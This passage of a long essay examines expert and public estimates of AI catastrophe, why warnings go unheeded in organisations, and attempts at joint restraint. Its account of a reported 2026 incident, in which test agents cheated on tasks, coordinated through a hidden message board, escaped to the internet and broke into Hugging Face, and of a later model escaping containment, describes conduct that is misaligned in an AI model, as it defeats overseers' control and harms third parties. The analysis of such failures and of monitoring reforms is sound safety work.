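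Some sceptics did stay away from the survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part and criticised how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts inferred from a very small informal poll that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have had similar reasons. If that 10 per cent all put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents think like the people who responded, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5 per cent.

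A larger survey gives a different impression. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers in June and July 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first, with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Another 4 per cent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, which the researchers counted separately. When asked about AI as a whole, 87 per cent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number of people invited. (Their published response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who opened the survey and started it.)

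Both results can be true. A researcher may think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But a 5 per cent chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is a strong reason for anyone who takes the figure literally to put extinction first. Some of the researchers who say "5 per cent" may mean only that they can't rule extinction out. Others may believe the figure but, because of scope neglect, not feel how large a loss it implies.

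Both surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Researchers answered them long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Forecasters and specialists in risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts thought it had roughly a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters 0.38 per cent. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

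The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their answers, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended heavily on how quickly AI improves. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. AI has since moved towards the second scenario in mental work. In September an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

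*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts in late 2025 to rate the severity of 24 risks from AI on a scale from 1 to 5. It used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. "Competitive dynamics", meaning developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to get ahead, scored 3.49. That put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

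The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions, and about 7 per cent if governments and companies take practical, affordable ones. For dangerous capabilities, the chance started higher and fell by about as many points, to 12 per cent. The experts therefore seem to think that competitive dynamics are as serious as the other leading risks and easier to reduce.

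Their broad definition of catastrophic harm includes any loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody dies. The table shows how much the questions differ. Its figures are medians, except for the average in the last row.

| Who answered, and when | What would have to happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
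| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | about 3% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Competition leads to a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or similar harm | 2030 | 16.6% |

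### The public

In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

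*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A worldwide slowdown in AI development would need support in all of these regions.

People can reasonably be very concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, such as a 1 per cent risk of extinction. On some questions the public expects less harm than experts do. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median answer was 35 per cent among the public and 62 per cent among experts.

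The public's estimates of the probability of extinction can depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. During the 2022 tournament, the institute found that people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Members of the public who answer "5 per cent" may be picking a small number from a familiar scale, and nobody knows how far AI researchers do the same.

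### Why informed people disagree

Experts may disagree about the risk because some have never studied the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it goes wrong. The other expected advanced AI to act more like an independent agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself.

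The least worried people knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, as a means to those goals.

Field thinks that explaining such ideas better would help. But doubt could also cause unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. The sample is also weak, because only 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

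In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

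Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap that remained. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult and that societies would respond to danger in time.

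These differences reflected two ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the arrival of humans on new continents, which often wiped out the large mammals living there. The two groups' estimates of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, including but not limited to extinction, were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried experts and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which matters for deciding whether to slow down now.

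The organisers chose people with strongly opposed views, so the experiment overstates how much experts usually disagree. But it does show that a long, well-informed debate may resolve very little.

### No record to check the estimates against

Estimates of the chance of extinction cannot be checked against a record of outcomes, as a weather forecaster's predictions of a 10 per cent chance of rain can. Even an uneventful decade would provide little evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in that decade at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and we consider them equally credible. If humanity survives, our belief in the higher estimate should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent.

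Researchers have tried judging forecasters on easier questions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025. Participants who answered these questions well did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than those who answered them badly.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts. This is some reason to think the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent was too low, since the panel in 2026 thought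 a catastrophe was about five times as likely if progress was rapid than if it was slow. But forecasters who underestimated AI progress could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

AI models can't provide an independent check either. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among researchers. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written.

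Without a record to check against, a group's estimate depends heavily on who is in the group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, about three times the researchers' average for a similar question. People who expect AI to be harmless don't usually go to such events. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

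How worried people are also affects which jobs they take. Some of the most worried people leave the labs, as Coxon did, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to join an alignment team. Hubinger's job is to study how AI could go wrong, so his estimate may be better informed than that of a colleague who works on products. It may also be higher because people with high estimates choose jobs like his.

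### The sceptics' case

If LeCun and the superforecasters are right, the builders have not overlooked a likely catastrophe, because there isn't one.

The fullest sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between what an AI system can do and what happens once people use it. A laboratory can double a model's abilities in months, but hospitals, banks and armies take years to change how they work, and they are most cautious where mistakes cost lives. This delay gives people time to notice and correct failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety doesn't depend on getting an AI's goals exactly right, because people can limit what the system has access to, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other dangerous machinery. They have since explained that by "normal" they don't mean that AI's effects will be small or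 easy to predict.

They also reject basing policy on probabilities of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics. For AI there are no past cases and no tested theory, so they think a figure such as 10 per cent is little more than a feeling. The same objection applies to LeCun's 0.01 per cent.

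Another objection is that arguments for catastrophe, like the self-interest argument, need several premises to hold at once. With five independent premises, each 70 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 17 per cent. The worried experts in the 2023 experiment applied similar reasoning to survival, which they thought required many things to go right. If it requires five independent things, each 70 per cent likely, the chance of survival is also 17 per cent. The result therefore depends on whether one starts by assuming safety or danger.

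Narayanan and Kapoor expected society to change more slowly than the technology, so rapid progress in mathematics or programming does not refute them. The break-in at Hugging Face is a bigger problem for their view, because it happened during testing, when companies' slow adoption of AI offers no protection. But it was also the kind of small, survivable failure that the sceptics expect people to learn from, and OpenAI paused some of its development afterwards. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments.

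### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may impress investors. The warnings may also frighten governments into passing rules that large companies can afford to follow and small competitors can't.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of "messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, according to Axios, is OpenAI, which has tried to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require independent audits of AI companies. This opposition supports the suspicion that OpenAI's warnings are only talk. But it counts against the theory that the company wants burdensome rules to keep competitors out, since compulsory audits would be burdensome. OpenAI might also sincerely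 want regulation but dislike these proposals.

Marketing can't explain all the warnings. Bengio and Hinton don't sell AI models, and the thousands of researchers who answered the 2023 survey weren't promoting a product by doing so. Coxon lost money by resigning, and Sam Altman gave such warnings before OpenAI existed. People who profit from AI also have at least as strong a motive to play down the danger as to exaggerate it, because a public that believed Hubinger might demand that the companies stop.

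### From an estimate to a decision

People at the labs who put the risk at 10 per cent or more are clearly aware of it, and they can go on building AI without contradicting themselves. In the middle row of Jones's table, a 10 per cent risk of extinction is too high to accept for faster growth alone, but worth accepting if AI also doubles life expectancy.

An estimate for a whole decade is also little help in deciding which model to hold back. If the entire 10 per cent risk came equally from 20 new models, each would carry a risk of about 0.5 per cent. The manager responsible for any one of them could accept Hubinger's estimate and still correctly say that her model was very probably safe to release.

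## How incentives and organisations weaken warnings

A company can go ahead with something dangerous even when some of its staff have seen the danger. Those staff may have a financial reason to think the danger is small, or may have got used to it because nothing terrible has happened yet. Or they may not have the power to stop the work. Researchers have studied these failures for decades, mostly outside AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of what its staff had noticed beforehand, which makes it possible to look for the same failures inside an AI company.

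### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in closed environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and then took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, all without being told to.

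The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI had tried could solve, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they found a place to leave messages and began dividing up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents called the attack unauthorised in their written reasoning but carried on, and a few refused to take part.

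Warning signs preceded the attack. The dates below are from OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the message board and decide that the test need not stop |
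| 5 July | After the agents overload a shared service, OpenAI opens a security investigation, makes repairs and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the tests down |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand agent transcripts. They did not examine how the company had handled the warnings, so the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI alone. The company had some reason to make itself look good, but it admitted that it should have responded sooner to the early signals, and Platformer notes that it did not have to publish this level of detail.

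### Beliefs that suit the believer

People tend to judge what is true or fair in ways that benefit them, often without noticing. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on it in the 1990s. Pairs of students read the same testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed how much the judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close. Then they tried to agree on a settlement, and both lost money if they took too long.

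In the first version, published in 1993, students playing the motorcyclist put a fair settlement $17,709 higher, on average, than students playing the driver. A second experiment, in 1995, showed how the difference arises. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and the other half learned them only after reading it and making their guesses.

| When students learned their roles | Gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge | Pairs that failed to settle |
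|---|---|---|
| Before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading | $6,936 | 6% |

The students had all read the same pages, and a good guess earned the same amount whichever side they were on, but knowing their role seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Telling them about the bias did not reduce it, apparently because they assumed that only the other side had it. In a later experiment, having students list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the gap from $21,783 to $4,676.

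Most people at AI companies are like the students who learned their roles first, since much of the evidence about AI risk reaches them after they have taken the job. The evidence is also ambiguous enough to leave room for bias. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, many security experts said basic controls could have prevented incidents of this kind. A lab might prefer to say that its models had improved faster than anyone expected, because then nobody is at fault and the product sounds impressive. Kai Chen, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was a combination of the two explanations.

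Nobody has repeated the lawsuit experiment with AI developers, and students arguing over a few dollars may not behave like engineers who fear for their lives. The same bias could affect critics whose careers depend on AI being dangerous.

### The money at stake

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it on data centres, equipment and energy for AI. Some of these commitments are leases that run for up to 30 years, so the companies would have to keep paying even if AI development slowed. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market now depends on AI, and that those shares make up a third of Americans' wealth. Many people who have never worked for an AI company would therefore lose money in a slowdown.

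Staff who own shares have more to lose from a slowdown. Suppose a two-year slowdown would cut the value of an engineer's $3 million in company shares by a fifth, or $600,000. If she values her life at $10 million, the slowdown is worth the loss only if it lowers her chance of being killed by at least 6 percentage points. If she thinks that chance is 5 per cent, she should oppose the slowdown even if it would remove the danger completely. If she thinks it is 20 per cent, she should support a slowdown that removes a third of the danger. Believing the lower figure lets her protect her money without thinking less of herself. Resigning can also be expensive, as it was for Jacob Coxon.

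Owning shares can also make people more careful, since a serious accident would lower the share price. But it encourages them to prevent the accidents that investors would notice, and a small reduction in the chance of extinction has little effect on the price.

Besides money, researchers can have a personal stake in solving a problem and being the first to do so. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying of the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. A researcher close to a breakthrough may not want to stop for six months while somebody else makes it.

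### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

Financial interests can also affect which rules a company supports. Alex Bores suspects this of OpenAI, which he accuses of calling for regulation while lobbying against compulsory audits.

In Axios's report on the charge, OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. That policy came out the following week, but it is voluntary and does not address audits.

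OpenAI does ask for binding rules elsewhere. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require AI developers to secure their systems, and on public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to advocate international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

None of this answers Bores directly. OpenAI's call for "harmonized frameworks" is consistent with honestly wanting one national system of oversight instead of a different audit law in every state. But a company that wanted no effective rules could say the same, because it can support a law that nobody is about to pass without giving anything up. OpenAI would be more convincing if it backed a particular bill that had a good chance of passing and would require the company to spend money or time.

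### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, partly through luck. It should worry people because it shows that something can go wrong, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people often treat it as a success.

In one experiment, participants including students and NASA staff judged a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, he had skipped a review by other engineers and failed to look into a possible design flaw. In one version of the story, the mission went perfectly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. Although the manager had made the same decisions in all three, participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape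 as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who heard that earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same probability of damage. They seem to have felt safer despite knowing the odds.

It makes a large difference how an organisation records such an event. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that agents escape in 1 per cent of tests and that they escape in 10 per cent, and that one escape in ten does serious harm. In the next test an agent escapes but does no harm. If she records an escape, she should now put the chance that the higher rate is correct at

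0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91 per cent.

If she records only that no harm occurred, the same calculation gives

0.990/(0.990 + 0.999) = 49.8 per cent,

so she learns almost nothing. Both records are accurate.

OpenAI's response on 5 July resembles the second record. Its staff closed the faults they had found, restarted the service and went on testing. Within three days the agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had learned that one route was unsafe but had not yet understood that its agents would look for others. This differs slightly from what Dillon and Tinsley describe, because the staff did treat the event as a problem.

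The break-in could become a near miss that reassures people. Amodei warned that it is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, or because it seems to be one company's failure. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own models broke into real systems during tests. Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet. One of the three independent investigators went further, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

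A near miss can make people complacent or more cautious, depending on how it is described. In a 2012 study of hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less inclined to protect themselves after hearing that past storms had left a house undamaged. When they also heard how close the house had come to being damaged, they became more cautious. OpenAI and Amodei make caution more likely by describing the break-in as a warning shot.

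### How NASA got used to a fault

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber rings were supposed to form a seal. Engineers had known about damage to these rings for more than four years.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly a decade on the records and interviews, and found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Many people had concluded that the managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan found that over several years, managers and engineers had come to accept a fault they would have refused to accept at the start. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

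In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially recognised it as a risk, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence for accepting the risk on the next flight.

1. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings. The design did not allow for any such damage. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, so they judged it safe to continue.
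2. Damage returned on later flights, usually within the limit that the tests had suggested. Engineers began to expect it.
3. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot beyond the first ring. A few months later they found a joint in which the first ring had failed and the second was damaged. NASA formally barred further launches until somebody resolved the problem, then waived the bar before every flight.
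4. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was patchy, since a ring had also suffered damage on a warm day. Thiokol's managers discussed it among themselves, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

No step was much larger than the one before. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official investigation, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

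Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in 1999 that Vaughan mistook power for culture, because managers under pressure to launch overrode engineers who objected. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in writing six months before the launch that the fault could kill the crew, so the danger had not come to seem normal to everyone. Boisjoly also said that on the night before the launch, managers expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when NASA's usual standard was for Thiokol to prove that it was safe. Vaughan's account also has a selection problem, because organisations often accept small departures from their standards without a disaster following, and few people write about those cases.

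There are signs of a similar process at OpenAI, but they are weak. AI agents have found ways to cheat on their tasks for at least a decade, usually harmlessly, so staff may not have been alarmed to find another agent somewhere it shouldn't have been. The incidents that Fried and Sabin describe go back to October 2025, when models uploaded files to public websites without permission. The strongest sign is from 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to agents moving through the network and let the test continue. But this would show that OpenAI's standards had slipped in Vaughan's sense only if staff would have stopped the same test a year earlier, and OpenAI has not published records that show whether they would have.

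### The problem of many hands

People can also fail to act on a danger because each of them knows about or controls only part of it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson thought that each official remains responsible for what he or she personally did or failed to do, even if others contributed. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they could not have known. He also rejected blaming everybody equally, because that lets the people who did most escape.

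This explanation fits the Hugging Face case better than any other. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, and on-call staff had traced the June alert to the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed, so they restarted the tests without knowing what either group had found.

Having many people involved isn't always a weakness. In a famous 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. Of those who thought that four others could hear it, only 31 per cent did. But if five people each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them will is

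1 − 0.69⁵ = 84 per cent,

which is almost the same as for one person alone.

Five half-attentive people can be as good as one attentive person if any of them can raise the alarm and stop the work. But if a warning has to pass through all five in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the end of the chain only 33 per cent of the time. A company can improve its chances of stopping a dangerous test by letting more people stop tests themselves.

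OpenAI says it has written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false, they are supposed to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced, who had to prove that there was danger.

### Has OpenAI learned from its warnings?

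OpenAI has slowed down more than once. In July 2026 it said it had paused its own staff's use of a new model because the model had worked around a security check. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might be a critical cybersecurity risk. The pause covered the newest models OpenAI intended to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

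The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run manually. If the alert was of the most severe kind, the 30-minute rule should have stopped the run much sooner.

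OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had resumed training by 24 October, according to Reuters, but abandoned the run involved and planned to retrain that model from scratch. It also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September it delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

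OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had begun training its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the run should stop automatically. OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants.

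OpenAI's response improved. In the summer, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the decision to shut the tests down, compared with less than three hours in September. The pauses also delayed OpenAI in a competitive market, which a company that ignored warnings completely would not have accepted.

The cause of the change is less clear. By late September OpenAI faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and a Senate investigation, so it might have paused to satisfy investigators. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that staff can now make themselves heard, because it followed researchers' concerns rather than a break-in by that model. But that decision came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, so outside pressure may have influenced it too.

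NASA's history is a reason not to judge safety reforms too early. After Challenger, it grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint that had failed and reorganised its safety staff. In 2003 it lost Columbia and another seven astronauts because a piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The official investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain the accident.

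OpenAI's later conduct could provide better evidence, including how often it waives its own rules, as NASA did with the bar on launches. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". If OpenAI goes ahead whenever a case is incomplete, the documents will have little effect. Who writes them also matters. A team that wants to continue its own run is in the same position as the students who knew their roles, and Babcock and Loewenstein's results suggest that it should at least have to list the weaknesses in its argument.

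Another test is what happens when employees disagree. Under OpenAI's new reporting policy, staff who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. Thiokol's engineers also took their objections to senior managers, who approved the Challenger launch. A useful measure would be how often OpenAI's leaders side with the employee, especially when the incident is still secret and disclosure would delay a product.

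The number of incidents that OpenAI reports will be harder to interpret than the delay between an incident and its disclosure. A rise in the number could mean that its models are behaving worse or that its staff are finding and disclosing more. The uploads of October 2025 took about 11 months to become public. OpenAI now promises to publish incidents within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor one. More complicated cases, including those that involve other companies, have no fixed deadline.

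## Attempts by AI developers to hold back together

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, so a company can slow down when it wants to. But in Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that all labs follow. The fourth premise of the self-interest argument, that whoever sees the danger can stop it alone or with others, therefore depends mainly on whether other labs also hold back. AI developers and their staff have tried to arrange joint restraint several times since 2023.

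### When groups manage to restrain themselves

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better at this than large ones. One reason is that each member of a small group bears a larger share of the damage it causes. On the lake with ten boats, an owner who fished hard bore $2,000 of the $20,000 of damage he caused. If there were only two owners, each would bear $10,000, which is what the extra catch was worth, so neither would gain by fishing hard. Olson thought that large groups usually need compulsion, or some benefit that only contributors receive.

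Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, looked for groups that had cooperated without being forced to by outsiders. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishermen used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they listed all the good spots and began drawing lots for them each September. Each boat moves along one spot every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. They need no inspectors, because a fisherman who finds an intruder in his spot will object, and the others will back him to protect their own turns.

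Across many such cases, Ostrom found that successful groups knew who belonged, agreed on clear limits, watched one another and punished people who broke the rules, usually mildly at first. They also needed governments to let them make their own rules.

The more likely a lab is to be caught cheating, the smaller the punishment needed to deter it. Suppose a lab that has promised to slow down could gain $5 billion by racing in secret. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, any fine above $10 billion makes cheating unprofitable. If they have a 10 per cent chance, the fine has to exceed $50 billion. With no fine, inspection helps only if rivals respond to what the inspectors find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond by racing too.

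Joint restraint is most likely when the parties are few, can observe one another, face consequences for cheating, and agree where the limit is. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments show how much the last condition matters, since cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger began.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement of this kind. Refrigerators and spray cans contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed a treaty to halve CFC production within about a decade. In 1990 the members agreed to end production altogether, and every country has since joined.

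A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments could track how many tonnes they produced. Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers. Scientists can still detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

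It also helped the treaty that the United States had good reason to act first, whether or not other countries followed. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs alone would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If every country took part, the benefits to the United States would be about $3.6 trillion. In Gan's model, by contrast, an AI lab that slows down alone ends up worse off.

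CFC makers could also sell substitutes, but a lab that slows down has no substitute worth as much as being first. Dangerous capabilities cannot be measured in tonnes, as CFCs can. An agreement on AI would be easier in one way, because only a few companies are at the frontier. A similar penalty might also be possible, because the handful of firms that make the most advanced chips could refuse to sell them to a developer that stayed outside the agreement.

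The table compares the treaty with five attempts at restraint in AI.

| Attempt | Who agreed | How others could check | Penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community, later every country | Production figures, air samples | Loss of trade | Half of 1986 production, later zero |
| Letter asking for a six-month pause, March 2023 | No frontier lab | No method proposed | None | No model "more powerful than GPT-4" |
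| *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI staff, July 2026 | More than 1,300 individuals | Asked for tools to do this | None | None |
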